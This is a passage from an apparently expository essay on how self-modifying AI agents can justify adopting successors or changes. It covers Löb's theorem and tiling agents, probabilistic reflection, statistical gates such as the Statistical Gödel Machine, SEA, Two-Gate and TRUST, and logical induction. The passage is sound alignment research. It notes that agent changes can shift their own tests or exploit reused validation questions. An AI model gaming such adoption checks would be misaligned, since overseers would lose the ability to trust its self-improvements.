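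This approach works only for goals stated in terms of the countdown κ. The sentence "nothing will ever go wrong" does not mention κ, and when κ = 0 the agent cannot prove it by trusting its successor. Only someone outside the system who already accepts that it is sound can conclude that nothing will ever go wrong. The agent still cannot approve a slightly stronger successor, such as one with the extra axiom κ > 0.

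Related constructions need further assumptions. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) translates Fallenstein and Soares's earlier tiling proof into diagrams of causes and effects, and finds simpler conditions under which it works. The agent must still be able to prove certain convenient facts about its environment. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a variant called model polymorphism in HOL, an established proof assistant. They had to assume an infinite hierarchy of "large cardinals", infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove they exist. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) declined to count the idea itself as a contribution of their paper, and MIRI replied that the idea had already passed peer review for a 2014 conference.

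### Payor's change to what the agent must prove

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) keeps the axioms and changes the sentence that the agent has to prove. It adapts a toy problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 post by the LessWrong user cousin_it. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The designers want the program, and every successor in any chain of accepted successors, to take the chocolate. They also want it to accept a broad range of successors, not only exact copies of itself.

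Call a program X good if every program in every chain of successors starting with X takes the chocolate. Payor's first program, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y exactly when T proves good(Y), written □good(Y). If T is sound, Bot is good. But Bot accepts itself only if T proves good(Bot), which requires T to prove □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y. If Y refuses the chocolate, T can refute good(Y), so T would also prove that it never proves good(Y). T would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

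X becomes far too trusting if it takes the shortcut of accepting Y whenever T proves "if X is good, then Y is good". Suppose Y refuses chocolate. If T proves the conditional, X accepts Y, so X is not good and the conditional is true. T can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem T proves the conditional, and X accepts Y.

The 2017 post avoids this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. Program X accepts program Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X then accepts itself, since it cannot lose in fewer steps than itself. It also never loses. X cannot lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can lose in one step, so X cannot lose in two, and so on for every number of steps. Like the countdown with κ, this relies on a number that is different at each stage.

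Payor instead puts the proof inside the definition. Call X good* if X takes the chocolate and □good*(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts. The definition refers to itself, but only inside □, where Gödel's method makes this legitimate. The new program, Bot*, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good*(Y). To accept itself, it needs T to prove that for every Y,

if □good*(Y), then □good*(Y).

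This has the form "if A, then A", so the proof is trivial. Bot* also accepts every successor that Bot would accept, and it accepts Bot, which Bot itself could not do.

Payor thinks Bot fails because it looks for one proof, of fixed length, that covers all later proofs of any length. Bot* needs to prove only that when a successor comes along, some proof about that successor will exist. He says he can't clearly explain why this makes the difference, and he credits the idea to a post from 13 years earlier.

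The trivial proof also establishes less. T proves that every accepted successor will come with a proof, but not that the successors will take the chocolate. Someone who knows that T is sound can conclude that they will by following the chain one program at a time. Soundness matters here because a consistent T can still prove the false sentence "T is inconsistent". Such a T would prove □A for every A, and so would prove good*(X) for any program X that it proves takes chocolate, even one that accepts every successor. Bot* would accept X. The original Bot would reject it, since T could also prove that X accepts programs that refuse the chocolate.

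Even with a sound T, Bot* rejects some reasonable successors. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y when T proves that a proof of good*(Y) exists, without finding that proof itself. Payor calls the repair brittle and quite specific to this problem.

Such trust also fails for goals that somebody must reach eventually, such as pressing a button. An agent X counts as live if it presses the button or hands over to some Y that T proves is live. A program W that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is then live exactly when T proves that W is live. Like Henkin's sentence, "W is live" is equivalent to its own provability, so T proves it by Löb's theorem. An agent that trusted provably live successors could therefore approve W, and nobody would ever press the button.

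### Trust with probabilities

Another approach is to let the agent be slightly unsure of itself. Armstrong's "Probabilistic Löb theorem" (2013) replaces "T proves A" with "A has probability at least 1 − a" and examines whether Löb's proof still works. According to Demski, Armstrong noted that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but gave no positive tiling result from this.

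"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz, describes a reasoner that knows its own probabilities almost exactly. Let ℙ be a function that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a language, including sentences about ℙ. The paper's reflection principle is that for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < ℙ(A) < b, then ℙ(a < ℙ(A) < b) = 1.

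For example, a reasoner that assigns A a probability of 0.7 is certain that it assigns A a probability between 0.69 and 0.71. The paper proves that some ℙ satisfies this principle and the laws of probability, and assigns probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic.

A paradoxical sentence shows how ℙ avoids contradiction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "ℙ(G) < 1/2". If ℙ(G) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of G, so ℙ(G) would be 1. If ℙ(G) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so ℙ(G) would be 0. Therefore ℙ(G) = 1/2. The reasoner knows this value to any finite precision, but it assigns probability 1/2 to ℙ(G) being below 1/2.

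Fact 3 in Löb's proof fails here. Its probabilistic version would be that if a sentence has a probability of at least 1/2, the reasoner is certain that it does. G has a probability of exactly 1/2, but the reasoner gives the sentence "ℙ(G) ≥ 1/2" a probability of only 1/2.

This ℙ is still far from a usable reasoner. It assigns probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, and no program can compute such a function. For every positive whole number n, the reasoner is also certain that ℙ(G) lies within 1/n of 1/2, yet it gives even odds to ℙ(G) being strictly below 1/2, so it must allow for a gap that is positive but smaller than every 1/n. Standard probability theory excludes this by requiring the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Without that requirement, a reasoner can be certain that somebody will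 eventually press the button while giving each particular day a probability of 0, so procrastination remains possible.

Trusting a successor also takes more than knowing one's present probabilities. The agent needs something like the rule that if the successor will assign A a probability of 0.9, the agent should assign it 0.9 now. Logical inductors, which are computable reasoners that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit, satisfy an approximate version of this rule in the long run. Demski discusses another construction, reflective oracles, which let probabilistic agents reason about themselves by allowing a computation to look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. This makes trust easy, but the agent no longer satisfies the Vingean principle, because it can foresee everything its successor will do.

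Researchers disagree about how much probability helps. Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. He would also rather prove properties of a whole system than prove every action safe. A commenter on Payor's post suggested accepting a small chance of failure at each generation. If the nth successor fails with a probability of at most 0.01/2ⁿ, the endless chain fails with a probability of at most 1%. Payor replied that one first needs a reason to trust the probabilities about safety, and that he expects whatever works with probabilities to work in logic too. His question about where the probabilities come from is a good one, but it applies equally to the axioms of a proof-based agent. Demski's preference seems reasonable for any agent that has to act under uncertainty anyway.

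Some of Löb's reasoning may carry over to probabilities. A related result, the subject of LessWrong's *Payor’s Lemma*, is that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. The proof is shorter than Löb's:

1. T proves x → (□x → x), which is true in any logic of this kind.
2. By facts 1 and 2, T proves □x → □(□x → x), and so by the assumption □x → x.
3. By fact 1, T proves □(□x → x), and so by the assumption x.

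The proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence or fact 3, the one that fails for G. Demski hopes the proof can replace Löb's theorem in explaining how agents that can read each other's code might cooperate.

### Which new procedures the obstacle affects

The obstacle arises when an agent's only reason to trust a candidate is that the candidate relies on a proof system at least as strong as the agent's own system, T. A stronger system is no easier to trust than an equal one, because it proves everything T proves, so a proof that it is sound would also show that T is sound.

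This problem does not affect most useful algorithms. To adopt a new sorting routine, the agent can prove that for every list, the routine outputs the same items in the right order, without predicting any particular output. The proof is about lists, not about what T can prove, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

If a new theorem prover returns complete proofs, the agent can check them with its old checker and needs no general trust in T. If it returns only the verdict "T proves A", the agent learns □A, but needs □A → A to act on A. By Löb's theorem, the agent cannot prove this implication for any sentence A that it cannot already prove. It can avoid the problem by storing and checking the proofs, which takes extra memory and computation.

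The candidate that got 90 of 100 test questions right does not rely on a proof system, so Löb's theorem does not prevent the agent from trusting it. The agent still needs some reason to expect the candidate to do well on later questions. Löb's theorem would become an obstacle again if the candidate also took over the core and decided by proof which procedures to adopt next.

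## Requiring a statistical test

Instead of a proof, an agent can require test results that a candidate no better than the incumbent would be unlikely to achieve. The agent then needs no axioms about the world and no prior for the candidate's success rate, but the test questions must resemble those it will face later. It must also accept some chance of adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (a wrong adoption).

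COMPOSER, an early program of this kind that Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong described in 1992, improved a planner by adding rules to guide its search. A rule can shorten the search and still slow the planner down, because checking whether the rule applies also takes time. So COMPOSER measured each rule's effect on sample problems and added the rule only when the results gave enough statistical confidence that the planner would do better on average.

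Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the same decade, reviews past changes by calculating the average reward per step since the start and since each change that is still in place. These averages must rise from each change to the next. If the machine has earned 0.80 per step since the start, 0.85 since its first change and 0.83 since its second, it undoes the second change. The algorithm does not calculate how easily luck could have produced these averages, so a lucky run can keep a bad change in place until a later review.

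### A lower bound on the success rate

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value. Suppose n independent test scores lie between 0 and 1 and average m. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true mean is at least

m − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The agent in the running example can adopt its candidate if this lower bound is above 0.80, the incumbent's known success rate. If the agent sets δ to 0.05, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of passing.

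The candidate got 90 of 100 questions right. With n = 100, the formula subtracts 0.122, so the lower bound is about 0.78 and the candidate fails. If the agent asks another 100 questions and the candidate again gets 90 right, the formula subtracts only 0.087. The lower bound is then about 0.81, and the agent can adopt the candidate.

Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1. When answers are either right or wrong, the agent can calculate the probabilities exactly. A candidate with a true rate of 80% would get 90 or more of 100 questions right about 0.6% of the time, so an agent using an exact test at the 5% level would adopt the candidate after the first 100 questions.

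The 5% is the chance that a candidate no better than the incumbent passes the test, not the chance that an adopted candidate is no better. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 candidates and only 10 are better than the incumbent. If the test passes all 10 and 5% of the others, the agent adopts about 60 candidates, and about 50 of them are no improvement. The agent with the low prior was in this situation.

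### Why a series of changes needs an error budget

An agent that writes its own candidates can test many of them. If ten candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. With a hundred candidates, it is over 99%. If the agent mistakenly replaces the incumbent with a worse candidate, the next candidate only has to beat that weaker version.

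The agent can set an error budget, a limit on the chance of making any wrong adoption over the whole series, and divide it among the tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the limit holds even if the tests depend on one another. If ten candidates share a budget of 5% equally, each gets 0.5%. For 180 right answers out of 200, Hoeffding's formula then subtracts 0.115, and the lower bound falls to about 0.785. The candidate fails again with the same results because the agent is running ten tests, and each one could mislead it.

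More questions can make up for this. A candidate that keeps scoring 90% needs 150 questions if it has the whole budget, 265 if ten candidates share it, and 496 if a thousand do. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A small advantage takes far more questions to establish. A candidate that scores 81% needs about 15,000, even with the whole budget.

To divide δ equally, the agent has to know how many candidates there will be. For an endless series, the shares have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. One rule gives the kth test a share of δ/(k(k + 1)), so the first test gets half of δ, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares add up to δ. If δ is 5%, the tenth test gets about 0.045%.

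### Watching a test as it runs

Hoeffding's bound also assumes that the agent decides in advance how many questions to ask. If the agent checks the bound after every answer and stops as soon as the candidate passes, the candidate has many chances to pass by luck. An agent that keeps asking until the candidate passes is certain to eventually adopt even a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent. An anytime-valid test avoids this problem because its error limit holds no matter how often the agent checks or when it stops.

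Such a test can take the form of a bet. Suppose the agent starts with an imaginary fortune of 1. Each right answer multiplies the fortune by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the candidate's true rate is 80%, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1,

so the agent can expect no profit, and if the rate is lower it can expect a loss. The fortune is an e-value, a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the candidate is no better than the incumbent. By Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that such a fortune *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With an error limit of 5%, the agent can adopt the candidate as soon as the fortune reaches 20.

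After 90 right and 10 wrong answers, the fortune is about 39. The agent earlier combined this number with its prior, but here it needs no prior and only compares the number with 20, so the candidate passes. If ten candidates share the budget, the threshold rises to 200 and the candidate fails. After 180 right answers out of 200, however, the fortune is about 1,540 and the candidate passes.

These stakes suit a candidate that is right 90% of the time. If the candidate's true rate were 83%, it would still be better than the incumbent, but the fortune would tend to shrink, so the agent would probably never adopt it. The agent may change its stakes during the test, as long as each stake depends only on earlier answers.

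A confidence sequence is another anytime-valid tool. It gives an interval after every question, and *all* these intervals contain the true rate with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses one. When it is tuned for 200 questions, its lower end is about 0.78 after 180 right answers out of 200, compared with 0.81 from Hoeffding's bound. It is lower because the interval must hold whenever the results are checked, and because it also sets an upper limit on the rate.

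### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, apply these methods to self-modification. Their Statistical Gödel Machine, first published in October 2025, keeps the Gödel machine's plan of changing itself only with justification, but accepts a statistical certificate in place of a proof. A statistical certificate is test evidence that the candidate beats the incumbent, with a stated bound on the chance of a false verdict. The machine works in rounds:

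1. *Proposal.* A proposer suggests a changed version of the current system, using the record of earlier proposals and results. In the experiments, the proposers made simple changes to the settings that control how a program learns.
2. *Evaluation.* The machine runs the incumbent and the candidate under matching conditions and records the difference in score. For a neural network, this means training both versions from the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the image experiments, a short screening with a few seeds comes first. Promising candidates go on to a confirmation with new seeds and longer training.
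3. *Commitment.* A gate overwrites the incumbent if the lower bound on the average difference is above zero, or if the e-value reaches its threshold. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

Unlike the agent in the running example, the machine does not have the incumbent's true score, so it has to estimate the difference between two scores. That difference can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, which doubles the amount that Hoeffding's formula subtracts. Establishing a 10-point advantage then takes about 600 pairs of answers instead of 150.

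The basic spending rule requires a planned number of rounds, B. Round t gets δ/(t·H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B, so the shares add up to the total budget, δ. Wu and colleagues improve on this with confirm-triggered harmonic spending, which uses a share only when a candidate reaches confirmation. With a budget of 10% over six rounds, the basic rule gives round 3 about 1.4%. If the first confirmation happens in that round, the improved rule gives it 4.1%.

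To compare the rules, the researchers added an artificial gain of 4 percentage points to every candidate at confirmation. The improved rule accepted the gain at its first confirmation, while the basic rule never did. But the first confirmation came in round 1 under the improved rule and in round 3 under the basic one, so luck in the screening may explain part of the difference.

In the main experiment, a network learned to sort small photographs into 100 classes. The gate accepted one of ten proposals, which raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 seeds. On a larger set of images, the gate rejected a change that gained 2.9 points in screening but lost 4.03 points in confirmation. It also rejected eight proposals for a program that could already balance a pole on a cart almost perfectly. On a simulated moon landing, it accepted a change that raised the average reward by 513 points.

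The rejections are more convincing than the acceptances. With 30 pairs and an error limit of 10%, Hoeffding's formula subtracts about 39 percentage points from the measured gain if the difference in accuracy could be anything from −100 to +100. A gain of 5.5 points is therefore far too small to certify with this formula unless the researchers assume in advance that the difference can vary only within a much narrower range.

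In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues withdraw some of their claims. They no longer count a gain on an easier image task as certified, and they note that the lower bounds plotted for the moon-landing task stay below zero.

The betting test in the first version was also flawed, because the fortune carried over from one candidate to the next. A good candidate could raise the fortune to the threshold, and a slightly harmful one could then pass because of those winnings. Ville's inequality doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that no bet has a positive expected profit. In the revision's calculations, each test starts with a fortune of 1.

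### What the budget costs

The revision includes simulations that are better suited to judging the method because the true value of every change is known. In one, a program chooses how finely to divide an interval to approximate an integral. When the program adopted changes after screening alone, 76.5% of the runs at one accuracy setting included a harmful change. None did when each change also had to pass a confirmation test, whether the tests shared an error budget or each had its own 5% limit.

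In the other simulation, a system received 40 proposals in each of 2,000 runs. Some proposals helped, some did nothing and some did harm. With a separate 5% test for each proposal, the system made at least one wrong adoption in 3.95% of the runs, and a shared budget reduced this to 0.15%. Nearly all the wrong adoptions were changes that did nothing, and with separate tests the system adopted a harmful change in only one run.

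When the best proposals had a gain of 0.25, the shared budget lowered the final utility slightly, from 1.30 to 1.25. When they had a gain of only 0.10, it lowered the final utility from 0.121 to 0.031, so the system lost about three quarters of its progress to avoid mistakes that did almost no damage. A shared budget makes more sense where a single bad change could do serious damage.

The chance of adopting a real but modest improvement also falls as the series goes on. Wu and colleagues calculate this for a candidate with a gain of 0.10 when each test is limited to 512 observations. Such a candidate has a 24% chance of passing confirmation if it is the first to reach it, 4.6% if it is the tenth, and 1.0% if it is the fortieth. The best possible test under the same limits would raise these figures to 62%, 15% and 4%, so a better test would help but not solve the problem.

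Wu and colleagues also prove that progress can stop. Suppose that every observation is a win or a loss, every test uses at most N observations, and the error shares have a finite sum. Then, with probability 1, the agent will adopt only finitely many changes, even if it keeps proposing real improvements forever. This is because any sequence of N results is at most 2ᴺ times as likely for a good candidate as for one that makes no difference, so a good candidate's chance of passing is at most 2ᴺ times the error share. Since the shares have a finite sum, the expected number of adoptions is finite.

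With 512 observations the multiple is 2⁵¹², so the theorem gives no useful estimate of when progress would stop. It also doesn't apply if the tests get longer as the shares shrink. By Hoeffding's formula, a candidate that scores 90% against the incumbent's 80% would need 185 questions if it were the first in an endless series and 385 if it were the tenth.

### When a change alters its own test

In a July 2026 paper, Sengupta considers agents that produce much of the evidence used to judge them. His system, SEA, keeps the language model fixed but lets the harness change. The harness is the prompts, tools and other software that turn the model into an agent. Changing it can affect which situations the agent meets later. For example, a coding assistant that gets faster at small repairs may receive more requests for them, and a test on the old mix of tasks would then not quite match its work.

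SEA's gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and calculates

lower bound = L − ε·W.

L is the lower end of a confidence sequence for the average gain. W measures the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, and ε is an assumed sensitivity to such shifts. The gate adopts the candidate if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss.

Since the series of changes has no planned end, the kth confirmation gets a share of the budget proportional to 1/(k·log²(k + 1)). Sengupta points out that an obvious scaling of these shares would make them total about 1.69 times the budget. His corrected rule gives the first confirmation about 61% of the budget and the tenth about 0.5%.

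Each statistical component has a published guarantee, but Sengupta describes their combination as "an empirical construct we do not prove safe". The correction works only if ε is a true limit on how strongly changes affect later tasks, and the agent has no way to estimate ε with a guarantee. Another component checks the incumbent's results for drift, but its method was designed for changes from outside the agent. Sengupta also concedes that the gate may block every change indefinitely.

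The experiments provide almost no evidence about the gate. They use 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, the full system solved 34 tasks and the same system with its algorithms switched off solved 29. But the gate was off in both versions, because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other algorithms combined.

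In a run with only the gate switched on, the gate adopted no changes, but the run solved 36 tasks, the highest score of all. Sengupta reasons that a run without changes is another run of the control system, and attributes the score to chance. If so, two runs of the same system differed by seven tasks, more than the five-task gain he credits to the full system.

### Gains on failures against losses on successes

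Agents often look for improvements by studying their failures, and a change that fixes these may break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when the gains are large enough to outweigh such losses. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, let G be the amount that improvement on failed tasks adds to the overall average score, and let D be the average size of the change on tasks where the incumbent succeeded. Then

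overall gain ≥ G − (1 − Z)·D.

In the running example, Z is 0.2. If the two procedures make independent mistakes and the candidate's true rate is 90%, it corrects 90% of the incumbent's failures, so G = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. It also gets 10% of the incumbent's successes wrong, so D = 0.1. The formula gives 0.18 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10, which is the improvement from 80% to 90%.

Cai and colleagues turn the formula into the Two-Gate rule. A candidate must show a large enough gain on failed tasks and a small enough change on the others, and the difference between the two must stay positive after allowing for estimation error in both. This puts a stated limit on the chance that the agent adopts a candidate whose true gain is below the calculated minimum.

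The guarantee also extends to a series of changes. If the error limits of all the steps add up to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the total improvement is at least the sum of the calculated minimums. The steps don't have to be independent.

The guarantee assumes that scores have fixed limits, that the test tasks represent what users will ask for, and that users' requests do not depend on which version of the agent they are using. Sengupta's work starts from the premise that requests do depend on the version. Cai and colleagues offer a correction for this case, but the agent must know before the change how far the requests could shift. It must also collect new reference data after each adoption, because the new version fails on different tasks.

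The Two-Gate rule stops working as an agent approaches a perfect score, because it counts the whole permitted change on successful tasks as a possible loss. Suppose the agent has adopted the 90% candidate and permits an average change of 0.1 on successful tasks. The rule then counts a possible overall loss of 0.09, while the next candidate can gain at most 0.10. If the estimation error is more than 0.01, no candidate can pass.

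A second rule avoids part of this problem by subtracting only the losses that the candidate shows in testing. But as the agent improves, the remaining gains get smaller and take more evidence to confirm. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the distance from a perfect score.

The experiment used DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. A language model proposed 288 changes to the harness it worked in. Further tests on separate problems suggested that 26% to 39% of the proposals, depending on how the model generated them, met a target for improvement. The original validation, which used 48 problems for each group of proposals, passed only 2 of the 288.

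One rejected proposal had an estimated gain of 0.146 on failed tasks, but with so few problems the lower bound was 0.038, just under the required 0.05. Later tests showed that it was an improvement. The experiment shows that a strict test on limited data misses real improvements, but the percentages have wide error ranges. The target is also much looser than the theorem requires. It allows an average change of 0.5 on previously successful tasks in return for a gain of 0.05 on failed ones, which guarantees an overall improvement only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of the time.

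### Limiting the share of bad adoptions

The budgets above limit the chance of even one wrong adoption. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a more permissive limit on the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of adopted changes that are bad. The share counts as zero if the agent adopts nothing. A change counts as bad only if it loses at least a chosen margin.

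Their gate, TRUST, uses an e-value test and sets the error limit for each round as

fraction spent × remaining budget × (adoptions so far + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. Each adoption therefore allows a more lenient limit later, because one bad change among many has less effect on the share. A language model reads the proposal and the history, and can assign more of the budget to a promising candidate. It has to do this before the test begins, so the guarantee holds even when the model judges badly.

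Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, in runs of 30 rounds. They compared it with a greedy gate, which adopts any candidate that scores higher on the validation questions. On average, 45.59% of the greedy gate's adoptions brought no real improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest fall in score within a run averaged about 5 percentage points for the greedy gate and 0.05 for TRUST.

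The greedy gate's final gain was surprisingly close to TRUST's, however. Averaged over the six combinations of benchmark and model, the greedy gate gained about 23.6 points and TRUST gained 24.8. PACE, an e-value gate by Zayx Shawn that limits the error within each round separately, gained about 22.4 points with an even smaller share of bad adoptions than TRUST. If only the final score matters, an agent would have lost little by adopting whatever looked better. TRUST's main advantage was that the agent hardly ever got worse along the way.

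The researchers also tried two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate. One, based on Hoeffding's bound, accepted three changes across all runs, and the other, which accounts for the variance of the scores, accepted none. Each benchmark had only 200 validation examples. Even with all 200 and an undivided 5% limit, Hoeffding's formula subtracts about 17 points from an estimated difference. The comparison left out the e-value test that Wu and colleagues use by default, so it may underestimate their method.

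TRUST performed much better than its guarantee requires. With the settings used, the theorem allows an expected 30% of adopted changes to lose 10 points or more, and it doesn't limit the number of smaller losses. The theorem also depends on an assumption about reused questions. Later candidates build on feedback from earlier tests, so they may do better on the validation questions than on new ones. Gao and colleagues assume that this advantage is no larger than a number β, and raise the standard of evidence to match. In one set of runs, raising β from 0 to 0.03 cut the share of adoptions that brought no improvement from 23% to zero. They give no method for finding the right β from data, so designers have to guess how much a candidate can gain from reused questions.

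## Letting procedures gain influence by their predictive record

An agent can let candidate procedures gain influence gradually instead of testing each one and then adopting or rejecting it. A fixed system can run several procedures side by side, let each one bet on the answers, and give more influence to those that predict well. This limits the harm from a bad candidate, which never gains much influence, and lets a good one start to influence the agent's answers before it has passed any test.

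### A simple mixture

In a simplified mixture, the agent assigns each procedure a weight and uses the weighted average of their probabilities as its own. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate answer the same yes-or-no questions. The incumbent gives each of its answers a probability of 80%, the candidate gives each of its answers 90%, and both are calibrated. The agent starts with a weight of 0.99 on the incumbent and 0.01 on the candidate. If the incumbent answers no and the candidate answers yes, the agent's probability for yes is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.207, close to the incumbent's 0.2.

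When the correct answer arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the procedure gave to that answer, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If only the candidate was right, its weight relative to the incumbent's rises by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If only the incumbent was right, it falls by a factor of 8. On average, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises by

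(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) − (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.175

per question. The unit of this gain is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. The candidate starts ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats behind, so on average it draws level after about 26 questions. After 50, its weight is typically around 98%. Luck matters a lot over such short runs, however. If the two procedures make independent mistakes, a candidate that is one standard deviation unlucky still has a weight of only about 1% after 26 questions.

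The agent with a 1% prior in the original example learned more slowly because it had to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. The mixture instead compares the two procedures' forecasts of the answers. A candidate that gave its answers 90% probability but was right only 80% of the time would score about 0.044 nats per question worse than the incumbent, so its weight would shrink.

The mixture also has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of questions, even if the later ones are nothing like the earlier ones. The probability that the agent gives to the whole sequence of correct answers is at least 0.01 times the probability that the candidate gives to it. The agent's total score, which is the logarithm of that probability, is therefore never more than about 4.6 nats below the candidate's. By the same argument, it is never more than about 0.01 nats below the incumbent's. But if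 both procedures start to predict badly, the agent will too.

A mixture can weight the forecasts it receives but cannot correct them. A candidate that claims 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time therefore gains just 0.031 nats per question and needs about 149 questions to match the incumbent's weight. The mixture can be overconfident even when both procedures are calibrated. If their mistakes are independent, the candidate is right about 69% of the time when the two disagree, but once it has nearly all the weight, the mixture gives its answer a probability of almost 90%. Someone betting against the mixture could then pay about 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the incumbent is right, when that bet is worth about 31 cents.

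### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction lets every efficient betting strategy make such corrections. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each sentence of a formal language as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell shares in φ. Sentences can be about numbers, the output of a computer program, or the reasoner's own prices.

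A separate deductive process slowly publishes sentences it has proved. By day n, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner must give sensible prices to sentences long before the process publishes them.

A trader is an algorithm that outputs a trading strategy each day. Its running time on day n must be bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices so far, including today's. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't make the trader switch abruptly from buying to selling.

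Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on a given day if it fits what the deductive process has published by then and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

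For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible losses grow only until the deductive process outputs the sentence. From then on, each purchase earns a sure profit of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5. Once the theorem appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

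### How the algorithm admits and budgets traders

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction works as follows:

1. It lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit on a given day makes no trade that day. Trader number k may trade only from day k onwards, so the algorithm handles finitely many traders each day.
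2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget and past winnings in some plausible world. Success therefore allows larger trades.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, the trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the firm as a whole can never lose more than $2.
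4. It searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The firm's total gain then stays below $1 for ever.

Step 4 requires the traders' strategies to be continuous. Suppose the algorithm raised the price of any share the firm wants to buy and lowered the price of any share it wants to sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that, for continuous strategies, this adjustment would leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to those prices by trying one set after another.

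If an efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do so. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that copy's position, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the firm's gains never reach $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

A candidate reasoning procedure can enter this system as a trader that bets on its own conclusions, if it runs fast enough. Other traders can bet on when it is reliable. For example, one might buy the candidate's answers to short questions and sell its answers to long ones, correcting the faults that the simple mixture could not.

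### What an inductor can learn about a candidate

Suppose a candidate announces one provable mathematical claim a day, though the proofs get longer and longer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches 1. If the price stayed noticeably below 1 on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying the claims and waiting for the proofs. They compare the candidate to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many formulas without proofs, and the inductor to Ramanujan's colleague G. H. Hardy. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he starts to believe new ones whose proofs are still far beyond him.

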